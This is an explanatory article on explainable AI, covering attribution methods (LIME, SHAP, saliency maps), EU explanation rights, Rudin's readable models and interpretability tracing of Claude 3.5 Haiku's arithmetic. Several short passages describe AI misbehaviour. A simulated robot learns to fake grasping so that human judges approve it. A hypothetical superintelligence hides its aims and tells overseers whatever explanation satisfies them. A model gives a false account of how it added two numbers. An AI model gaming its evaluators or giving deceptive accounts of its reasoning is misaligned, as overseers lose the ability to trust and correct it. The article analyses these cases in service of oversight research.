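# Explainable AI and the prospect of understanding a superintelligence from the inside

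## What explainable AI tries to provide, and why superintelligence changes the task

Explainable AI is research on methods that tell people why an AI system produced an output or how the system works. The field exists because engineers do not write the rules that the most capable systems follow. A programmer can point to the line of a tax program that computes a deduction, but a system that learned from examples has no such line, and even its designers often cannot say why it reached a particular result. Many researchers call the same work interpretability, and people use the two terms loosely. A 2020 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC uses "interpretability" for understanding how the underlying technology works and "explainability" for understanding how a system arrived at a given result.

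### Why access to the numbers is not enough

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through a great many simple units. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and one further constant, and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing anything below zero with zero:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the fixed rule. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes from one input to the next. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which stay the same once training ends.

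Training sets the parameters, which start out random. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each parameter would shrink the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this with more examples, millions or billions of times. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of error, but not the parameters' values, and the network may learn a rule that nobody wanted. A network that learns to sort film reviews may treat the word "horrible" as a sign of a negative review, which is sensible, and the name Daniel Day-Lewis as a sign of a positive one, which will mislead it about reviews of the actor's weaker films.

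A language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Take the words "The capital of Japan is" and GPT-3, a model whose dimensions OpenAI published in 2020. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; here there are five. It replaces each token with a list of 12,288 numbers that it learned in training. These lists are the start of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of the model reads from and adds to. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each layer has two parts. The first part, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "is" can pick up something from "capital" and "Japan". The second part consists of neurons and works on each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list instead of replacing it:

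stream after a layer = stream before it + attention's contribution + the neurons' contribution

After the last layer, the model turns the list for "is" into a probability for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens, and "Tokyo" should be among the most probable.

Anyone who has the model can print all of this. For these five tokens, the residual stream, counted once after every layer, comes to about 5.9 million numbers, and the model has 175 billion parameters. A person could redo the arithmetic and get the same answer, but still not know which numbers carry the idea of Japan, whether the model recalled a fact or completed a familiar phrase, or how it would answer a question about Japan's capital a thousand years ago. Researchers have disagreed about where a model stores such a fact. Some traced it to neurons in the middle layers, but later studies found it spread across much of the model.

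### Who wants an explanation, and for what

What counts as understanding depends on who is asking. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge an explanation by the decisions it makes possible, and should therefore state whose decisions they mean.

A user wants to know whether to rely on an output. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who needs to know whether an AI-assisted diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a map of the pixels that mattered does not establish. An explanation should lead the radiologist to trust good diagnoses more and bad ones less. If it raises trust in both, it has failed, even if the radiologist likes it.

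A person affected by a decision has a narrower interest in knowing which facts counted against them, whether those facts were correct, and what would have changed the result. A loan applicant can learn all of this without an explanation of the neural network's layers.

Engineers look for faults, including ones that ordinary testing misses. In 2017 researchers found that an image-recognition system had learned to identify horses by a copyright tag that appeared on many horse pictures. Such a system scores well on any test set with the same tags and fails on horse photographs without them. To repair it, an engineer needs a more specific finding than "layers 7 and 9 interact together", the kind of result Orgad and colleagues criticize in current work on network internals.

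A scientist may want an explanation of a model more than its predictions, because a model that predicts a natural process well may have picked up a regularity that no one has described.

The last audience is the overseer, a person or institution that must decide whether a system is safe to use and whether it pursues aims that its behaviour does not reveal. In a position paper, Orgad and colleagues argue, but do not demonstrate, that testing from outside cannot fully settle this, since the question concerns what the model is optimising for. Unlike the other audiences, the overseer gains little from explanations of single outputs, because a system with a hidden aim could behave well and give a respectable reason for everything it does.

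Research has served these audiences unevenly. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on this subject were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. They also note that most methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations, which the companies with the most powerful models often keep private. This is a particular obstacle for outside overseers.

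### From expert systems to legal rights

People wanted explanations from AI systems before explanations became difficult to give. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, used rules written by hand and could explain a diagnosis by listing the rules it had followed. SOPHIE, a tutoring system for electronics, already gave explanations that differed from its computation. It explained its troubleshooting in qualitative terms that a student could follow, but relied on a circuit simulator for the underlying calculations. By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained neural networks. In the 2010s public concern about racial and other bias in software for criminal sentencing and credit drew political attention to the work.

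The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, ran an Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021 that did much to establish the field and its abbreviation, XAI. The aim was to build "glass box" models that users could follow, so that they could tell when to trust the system, without a large loss of performance. The intended users knew the job themselves, such as an analyst sifting through images or an operator in charge of an autonomous vehicle.

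In the European Union, explanation has become a legal duty for some decisions. The broadest source of this duty is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose requirements the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified in February 2025. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The court suggested telling people to what extent different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not an intelligible explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material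 to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the competing interests.

Two newer directives add duties for consumer credit and platform work. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower's creditworthiness, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) lets the borrower obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and ask for a review. Member states must apply those rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). The Platform Work Directive (EUR-Lex) gives people who work through apps such as delivery services a right to an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. If the platform suspends their account or refuses to pay them, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this directive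 into national law.

The EU's AI Act contains a more general right to explanation. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of the decision. It covers systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which include employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the courts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify those uses as high-risk, and the obligations on the systems' makers, to 2 December 2027. How far anyone can rely on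 Article 86 before then is uncertain.

The GDPR may also change. The European Commission had proposed amending the regulation's article on automated decisions, but a draft compromise among member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a March analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

All these rights concern the reasons for a decision about one person, and a company can try to meet them without explaining what happens inside a network. But the court's words "actually applied" rule out a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

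### Three routes to an explanation

Researchers have taken three approaches. Post-hoc methods explain a trained model's output, usually from its inputs and outputs, and are not meant to describe its internal steps. The best-known kind, feature attribution, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Other researchers build models to be readable from the start, such as short lists of rules, or networks that must first predict human-named concepts and then derive the answer from them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a trained network's weights and activations what it computes, often by looking for circuits, which are connected parts that together carry out a task.

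The routes differ in how directly they deal with the mechanism, meaning the internal steps that cause an output. An explanation is faithful if it matches the mechanism, whether or not it sounds convincing. Explanations of a model like MYCIN were automatically faithful, but researchers have to establish faithfulness separately for each explanation of a large neural network.

### When the system knows more than its audience

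In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that no human can beat does not qualify, because it is superhuman at only one game and the people who study it know more about everything else. No system meets Bostrom's definition yet, so claims about explaining one rely on argument and on evidence from lesser systems. Expectations have been modest even for those systems. In a survey that the organisation AI Impacts published in 2024, many AI researchers doubted that people would understand AI decisions by 2029.

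Explanations have so far relied on what their audience already knows. The radiologist can judge whether a diagnosis rests on the right features because they can read a scan. Researchers saw that relying on the copyright tag was a fault because they knew what a horse looks like. The Austrian customer can spot a wrong income figure. Each compares the explanation with independent knowledge of the task, and a mismatch exposes an error in the model or the explanation.

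Suppose instead that a model recommends a drug compound and cites a chemical interaction that no chemist has described. The stated reason may be a discovery, a mistake, or a fluent story with no connection to the model's computation, and a chemist cannot tell which from existing knowledge. The chemist can reject a true reason because it looks strange, or accept a false one because it looks familiar. Training may make the second error more common if developers reward explanations that people find convincing. In a small precedent, also from 2017, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp objects, and it learned to place its gripper between the object and the viewer so that it only appeared to hold the object. The people judging it knew what grasping is, but they could not see enough to tell that the robot was not doing it.

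Some checks would still work, because people can often verify what they could never have found themselves. A mathematician can follow a proof line by line, and a laboratory can make the compound and test it. But a successful test shows only that the recommendation was good, not that the stated reason was the real one. Checking the reason requires evidence from inside the model. For example, researchers can intervene on the part that supposedly represents the interaction and see whether the recommendation changes as the explanation predicts. They need less knowledge of chemistry to do this, but they do need access to the model and a hypothesis about its parts that they can understand.

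Superintelligence would make explanations harder to check for some audiences than for others. Someone contesting a credit refusal would have little extra difficulty, because the facts in dispute concern their own life. A scientist would have more, but could run experiments. An overseer would have the most, because a system's hidden aim might affect its behaviour only in situations that nobody can safely stage, and a system that understood its overseers better than they understood it could give them whatever explanation would satisfy them.

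## How post-hoc explanations are computed, and how they fail

Three of the best-known post-hoc methods, LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, are kinds of feature attribution. A feature is a part of the input, such as an applicant's income, a word or a pixel. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change to the input that would have changed the output.

LIME, counterfactual explanations and the general form of SHAP only require running the model on new inputs, so people can use them without seeing the model's weights. Saliency maps require a calculation that runs back through the network.

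### LIME: a simple model of one small region

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply for inputs close to the one in question. For a text classifier, LIME takes four steps:

1. Delete a random selection of words from the text, and repeat this thousands of times.
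2. Run the classifier on each altered text and record its score.
3. Give more weight to the altered texts that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the scores. It adds up one coefficient for each word still present, and may use only a limited number of words, such as ten.

The coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

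Here f is the original model, and πₓ weights each altered text by its closeness to the original text x. L is the weighted squared difference between the scores of f and g, and Ω is a penalty that keeps g short.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that was also present in the test data.

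They also tested LIME on models that were simple enough to read and used at most ten features for any input. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features these models used. That is good evidence for small models, but LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of the parts it switches on and off. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, removing patches of the image will not reveal that. LIME's random sampling and fitting also add uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook.

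### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP treats the inputs as the participants and the model's score as the proceeds. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

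The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the model's expected score when only the inputs in S are available. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i. The second is the amount i adds to the score of that set. The formula is equivalent to revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the score when i appears.

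Consider two lending models that use an applicant's income (A) and debt (B). Both give the same applicant a score of 0.80, but they differ when some of the information is missing:

| Information available | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Debt only | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Two inputs can be added in two orders. In Model 1, income adds 0.10 if it comes first (0.60 − 0.50) and 0.30 if it comes after debt (0.80 − 0.50), an average of 0.20. Debt adds nothing if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes after income, an average of 0.10. In Model 2, income adds 0.20 and debt adds 0.10 in either order. SHAP therefore gives the same explanation for both models, with 0.20 for income and 0.10 for debt.

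Model 2 adds two separate contributions, while in Model 1 debt matters only in combination with income. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.55 or more and then loses the applicant's income record. The lender would refuse the application under Model 1, which scores it at 0.50, but approve it under Model 2, which scores it at 0.60. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the SHAP values.

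Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each input one score and add the scores up, only Shapley's formula has all three of the following desirable properties. The scores plus the starting value equal the model's output. An absent input scores zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs, that input's score does not fall. The formula determines how to divide the 0.30 between income and debt, but no such division shows how the two interact.

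LIME can give different numbers for the same applicant. Suppose it assigns a weight of 1 to the complete application, ½ to each application with one item missing, and ¼ to the empty one. Its coefficients for Model 2 are again 0.20 and 0.10, and the fit is exact. For Model 1 they are about 0.23 and 0.13, and the fit matches none of the four scores exactly. Such errors are a sign that the model is not simply adding, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of their size. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME produces Shapley values if it uses weights from a particular formula instead of its usual ones.

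SHAP values are hard to compute exactly because the number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each added input. A credit model with 20 inputs has more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. The software must also fill in the inputs missing from each set. It commonly draws them from other people's records as if the inputs were independent, which can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats applicants who could not exist.

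### Saliency maps: following the gradient

A saliency map shows which pixels of an image have the most influence on a classifier's score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it from the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each pixel changes slightly. Near a particular image I₀, the score S for a class such as "dog" is approximately linear:

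S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The list w has one number for each colour channel of each pixel. For each pixel, the map shows the largest of these numbers, ignoring the sign. Computing a map takes only one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the network's parameters.

These maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, although nobody had trained their network on object locations. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on locations.

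A gradient describes only very small changes. If a network is already certain that it sees a dog, changing any one pixel slightly may make almost no difference, even in the dog's face. Researchers have devised several variants to deal with this and to make the maps less noisy:

- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.
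- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network.
- GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer and produces a coarser map.

Even an accurate map shows where the influential pixels are but not how the network uses them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two almost identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other with the evidence for "transverse flute".

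### Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have led to a different decision. Their example is an applicant whom a lender refuses because of an income of £30,000, and who would have received the loan with £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for the input x′ that is closest to the real input x and produces the desired result:

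minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = the desired result

The answer depends on how the program measures distance, such as whether it treats an extra £15,000 of income as a bigger change than £5,000 less debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may involve something the applicant cannot change. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and argued that none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic. The EU's highest court suggested counterfactual explanations in the Austrian credit case.

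A counterfactual has an advantage over an attribution score because anyone who can run the model can check it by entering £45,000 and seeing whether the answer changes. But it covers only that one alternative. Many different models would approve the applicant at £45,000, including one that refuses again at £50,000. Rudin adds that the smallest change differs from person to person, and that the model may lack information that matters to the case. For image classifiers, the nearest counterfactual is often useless as an explanation because tiny changes to many pixels, invisible to a person, can change the label.

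### Maps that survive the destruction of the model

People tend to judge a saliency map by whether it highlights the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end, until no learned weights remained. After each stage they compared the new map with the original.

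Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM changed when the model's weights were randomized, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the signed scores lost nearly all correlation with the original ones as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map because the method multiplies gradients by the input image.

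In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. They found that such maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model.

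Later work has qualified the findings about particular methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. In its experiments, guided backpropagation passed the sanity check on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. An ordinary photograph with one prominent object may be a poor test, since almost any map will highlight that object.

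Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a newer kind of image classifier changed greatly when its weights were randomised, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong because, although a map that ignores the weights cannot be faithful, one that changes with them can still misrepresent the computation.

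### Why a score may not predict what the model will do

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a large group of methods including SHAP and integrated gradients, using attribution scores to predict how a model's output will change when a feature changes can be no better than guessing. People often make such predictions, for example by assuming that a positive score for income means more income would raise the model's output.

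The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. In the loan example, the scores 0.20 and 0.10 add up to 0.80 − 0.50. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

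A model whose only input is income shows the source of the problem. Suppose it gives an applicant on £30,000 a score of 0.60, and its average score over the baseline is 0.50. Completeness then requires the attribution to income to be 0.10, whether the score rises or falls with income near £30,000. Both are compatible with an average of 0.50, because the scores of people with much higher or lower incomes can offset the difference.

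Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this under two assumptions. The input must be able to vary around its present value, with some baseline cases outside that range. The type of model must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour in the range with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do. Then, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, there is a model that has both. It follows that for any test that uses only the scores,

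sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is how often the test detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. For a coin flip, the two add up to 1.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for all such models, but the methods might work better on the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output and whether small changes to it mattered at all, and checked the predictions by varying each input directly. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images.

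Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, but the theorem shows that values near zero do not establish this.

Their alternative is to choose a specific question and run the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. For a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output changes only gradually, about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of input features, so this works for a narrow question but not for a general search.

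### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

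Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on four datasets. On a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. On images, agreement depended on the size of the regions being ranked. LIME and SHAP agreed closely about large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

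Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. In a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the gradient for income is its weight. If the inputs are independent, the SHAP value for income is that weight times the difference between the applicant's income and the average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for income, however large the weight. Both numbers are correct, but a user who reads both as measures of "importance" will think they contradict each other.

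Few users make this distinction. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Explanations can also disagree when developers retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it ranks every pair. Suppose income and savings rise and fall together. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies mainly on savings. Any ranking that orders the two inputs must either change between the models or be wrong about one of them. A company that retrains its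 model every month could therefore give similar applicants different main reasons for its decisions, each faithful to the model in use at the time.

### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

How faithful an explanation is doesn't settle whether it helps people. The early user studies were encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which snow appeared with every wolf and no husky. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. After the students saw LIME's explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

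This shows that people can use an explanation to spot a fault they already understand, but not that they can tell good models from bad, because the experiment included no good model. In another experiment, online workers with no expertise in machine learning used explanations to compare two versions of the newsgroup classifier. The worse version scored higher on the standard test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a new collection of web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). The workers were good at picking the better version both with LIME and with a cruder method that removed the most influential words one by one, so the benefit did not depend on LIME's particular calculation. In a related experiment, workers improved the bad classifier by marking irrelevant words for removal, which took about 11 minutes of work over three rounds.

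Other findings are less favourable. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes, and one by Kaur and others in which data scientists misunderstood the tools and could not use them effectively to find faults. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which compares an explanation dashboard with a conversational assistant, reviews evidence that people's reliance on AI also depends on their expertise, their cognitive biases and the difficulty of the task. Success with wolves and snow is therefore weak evidence that explanations would help a doctor make a difficult diagnosis under time pressure.

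User studies can also favor explanations that seem right over ones that are accurate. Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP partly with evidence that its scores matched human intuition better than those of other methods. Such agreement is a reasonable check for a very simple model, where people can work out the right answer, but for a complex model it may only mean that the explanation is what people expected.

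### Rudin's case for readable models

To avoid these problems, Rudin recommends using models that people can read when the stakes are high, instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user cannot tell whether their case is in the other 10%.

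An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, by fitting a simple model that included race. It concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simple model could have used race to imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS does not use race.

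As an alternative, Rudin presents a complete model in three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A defendant can check these rules against their own record, and a judge can see that they ignore the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS also ignores it, but Rudin suspects many judges do not know this.

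The rules came from a learning algorithm that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but for these data it took less than a minute.

A readable model can be about as accurate as an opaque one, though many people assume otherwise. DARPA announced its explainability programme with a chart showing a trade-off between readability and accuracy, but Rudin points out that the chart had no data behind it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

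Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables in which every column already has a meaning, such as age or number of offences. One objection is that no readable model does what large language models do. No list of rules can translate a contract, write a program and then answer questions about both. Unlike such a column, a single token means little without the others, so a language model has to construct the useful quantities, and nobody can read how it does this. Some researchers are training networks with very few connections in the hope of making that construction readable.

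The reply does not justify every use of a language model. If a bank uses one to decide on loans, Rudin's challenge still applies, because a short scoring sheet might do equally well. Rudin proposed forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs as well. Such a rule would cover the bank's loan decisions, but it would not help an overseer judge a general-purpose system.

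### Applying these methods to language models

Attribution methods can run on a language model, with tokens as the inputs. Researchers are still developing this approach for models that take text and other inputs. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) calls Shapley values "a convincing candidate" for attribution, citing Lundberg and Lee's three properties. But attribution is harder with a language model than with a loan application.

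One problem is the length of prompts. A prompt of five tokens has 32 possible subsets, while a prompt of 1,000 tokens has more than 10³⁰⁰, so any Shapley value must be estimated from a tiny sample of them. Deleting tokens also produces broken sentences unlike most of the training text, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it handled the original. The output is also harder to explain than a classifier's single score, because a language model may write hundreds of tokens, each with its own probabilities. Orgad and colleagues make a similar criticism of research on the internals of language models, much of which studies the prediction of a single token even though people use the models to write long answers.

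Interactions between words also matter more. Suppose a model given the prompt "The capital of Japan is" assigns "Tokyo" a probability of 0.90, which falls to almost zero if either "capital" or "Japan" is missing. Shapley's formula gives each word a score of about 0.45. These scores correctly show that both words mattered, but they would be the same whether the model had recalled a fact or completed a familiar phrase.

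Explanation methods already disagreed severely when applied to a much smaller text model. Krishna and colleagues tested a network that sorted news sentences by topic and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the words appeared in the same position on both lists. They found more disagreement on text than on tabular data, and suggested that disagreement may get worse as the number of inputs grows.

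Developers sometimes have simpler options. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models, in which prompting and further training often worked better than interpretability methods. That comparison was about controlling models, not explaining them, but a developer who only wants different behaviour may not need an explanation. A user who wants one can ask the model for its reasons and get a readable paragraph instead of 1,000 scores, but someone still has to establish whether the paragraph is faithful.

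## The difference between explaining an output and understanding the mechanism

A language model can give a wrong account of how it reached a right answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95.

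Lindsey and colleagues also traced the features that led to the answer, meaning patterns in the activations that stand for something. They found two paths running side by side:

- A rough path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- An exact path finds only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

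The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither path carries a one. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features active when they traced the conversation that contained the explanation, so the model had not switched methods between the two prompts.

The reply about carrying is a confabulation, a fluent explanation that contains false claims. Lindsey and colleagues attribute it to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted the parameters until sums came out right, which produced the two paths. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations written by people, who describe carrying the one. Neither kind of learning requires the explanation to match how the model adds.

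### What an account of the mechanism has to do

The carrying account and the two-path account both give 95 and agree on every other sum the model gets right, so correct answers cannot show which account is true. An account of the mechanism must also predict what the model does with new kinds of input and what happens when someone changes an internal step, and it must be short enough for a person to use.

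Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was also active in text that contained no sum. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period had started at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of publication was 1959 + 36, or 1995. The researchers found these cases by looking through text that activated the feature, not by predicting them. But the feature's label explained what these seemingly unrelated passages had in common, and nothing in the model's reply about carrying would have led anyone to look at citations.

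In the citation example, Lindsey and colleagues also intervened inside the model, replacing the "6 and 9" feature with one for "9 and 9". Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, the predicted year should have changed from 1995 to 1998, and it did. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the last digit.

It does not rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 carries a one just as 6 + 9 does. A better test for that purpose would use digits that carry nothing. Suppose a researcher replaced "6 and 9" with "1 and 2" while the model was adding 36 and 59:

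| | Last digit | Rest of the calculation | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying account | 3 | nothing to carry, so the tens are 3 + 5 = 8 | 83 |
| Two-path account | 3 | the rough path still gives a sum near 92 | 93 |

The two accounts give the same result for the original sum, but their results differ by ten after the intervention. A convincing explanation can be wrong in this way without anyone noticing, because ordinary use never separates the steps.

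Intervention results also need careful interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues traced paths through a substitute model that is easier to read than the original but reproduces its activations imperfectly. They then intervened on the original model while holding some of its activations fixed, which guarantees part of the agreement with their diagram. They therefore give most weight to changes in the final output, because the procedure does not guarantee those.

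An explanation has to be brief because an account that isn't can be perfectly accurate and still useless. A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would predict every correct answer without explaining how the model finds it. The two-path account replaces that table with a 100-entry table for the last digits and a rough estimate. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, makes the general point with a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which cartographers draw a map of an empire at the scale of the empire itself and later generations find it useless. An explanation has to contain less information than the model, just as a map has to contain less than the territory.

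Demichelis concludes that the hope of complete transparency is vain and that people will only ever have partial interpretations. The map argument supports the claim about partial interpretations better than it supports pessimism. Every explanation leaves something out, but drivers can still find their way with a road map that omits the trees. Whether an omission matters depends on the question. The two-path account does not explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, which Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work. Someone checking the model's arithmetic can ignore this gap, but it matters to someone who wants to know when the model will do arithmetic unprompted.

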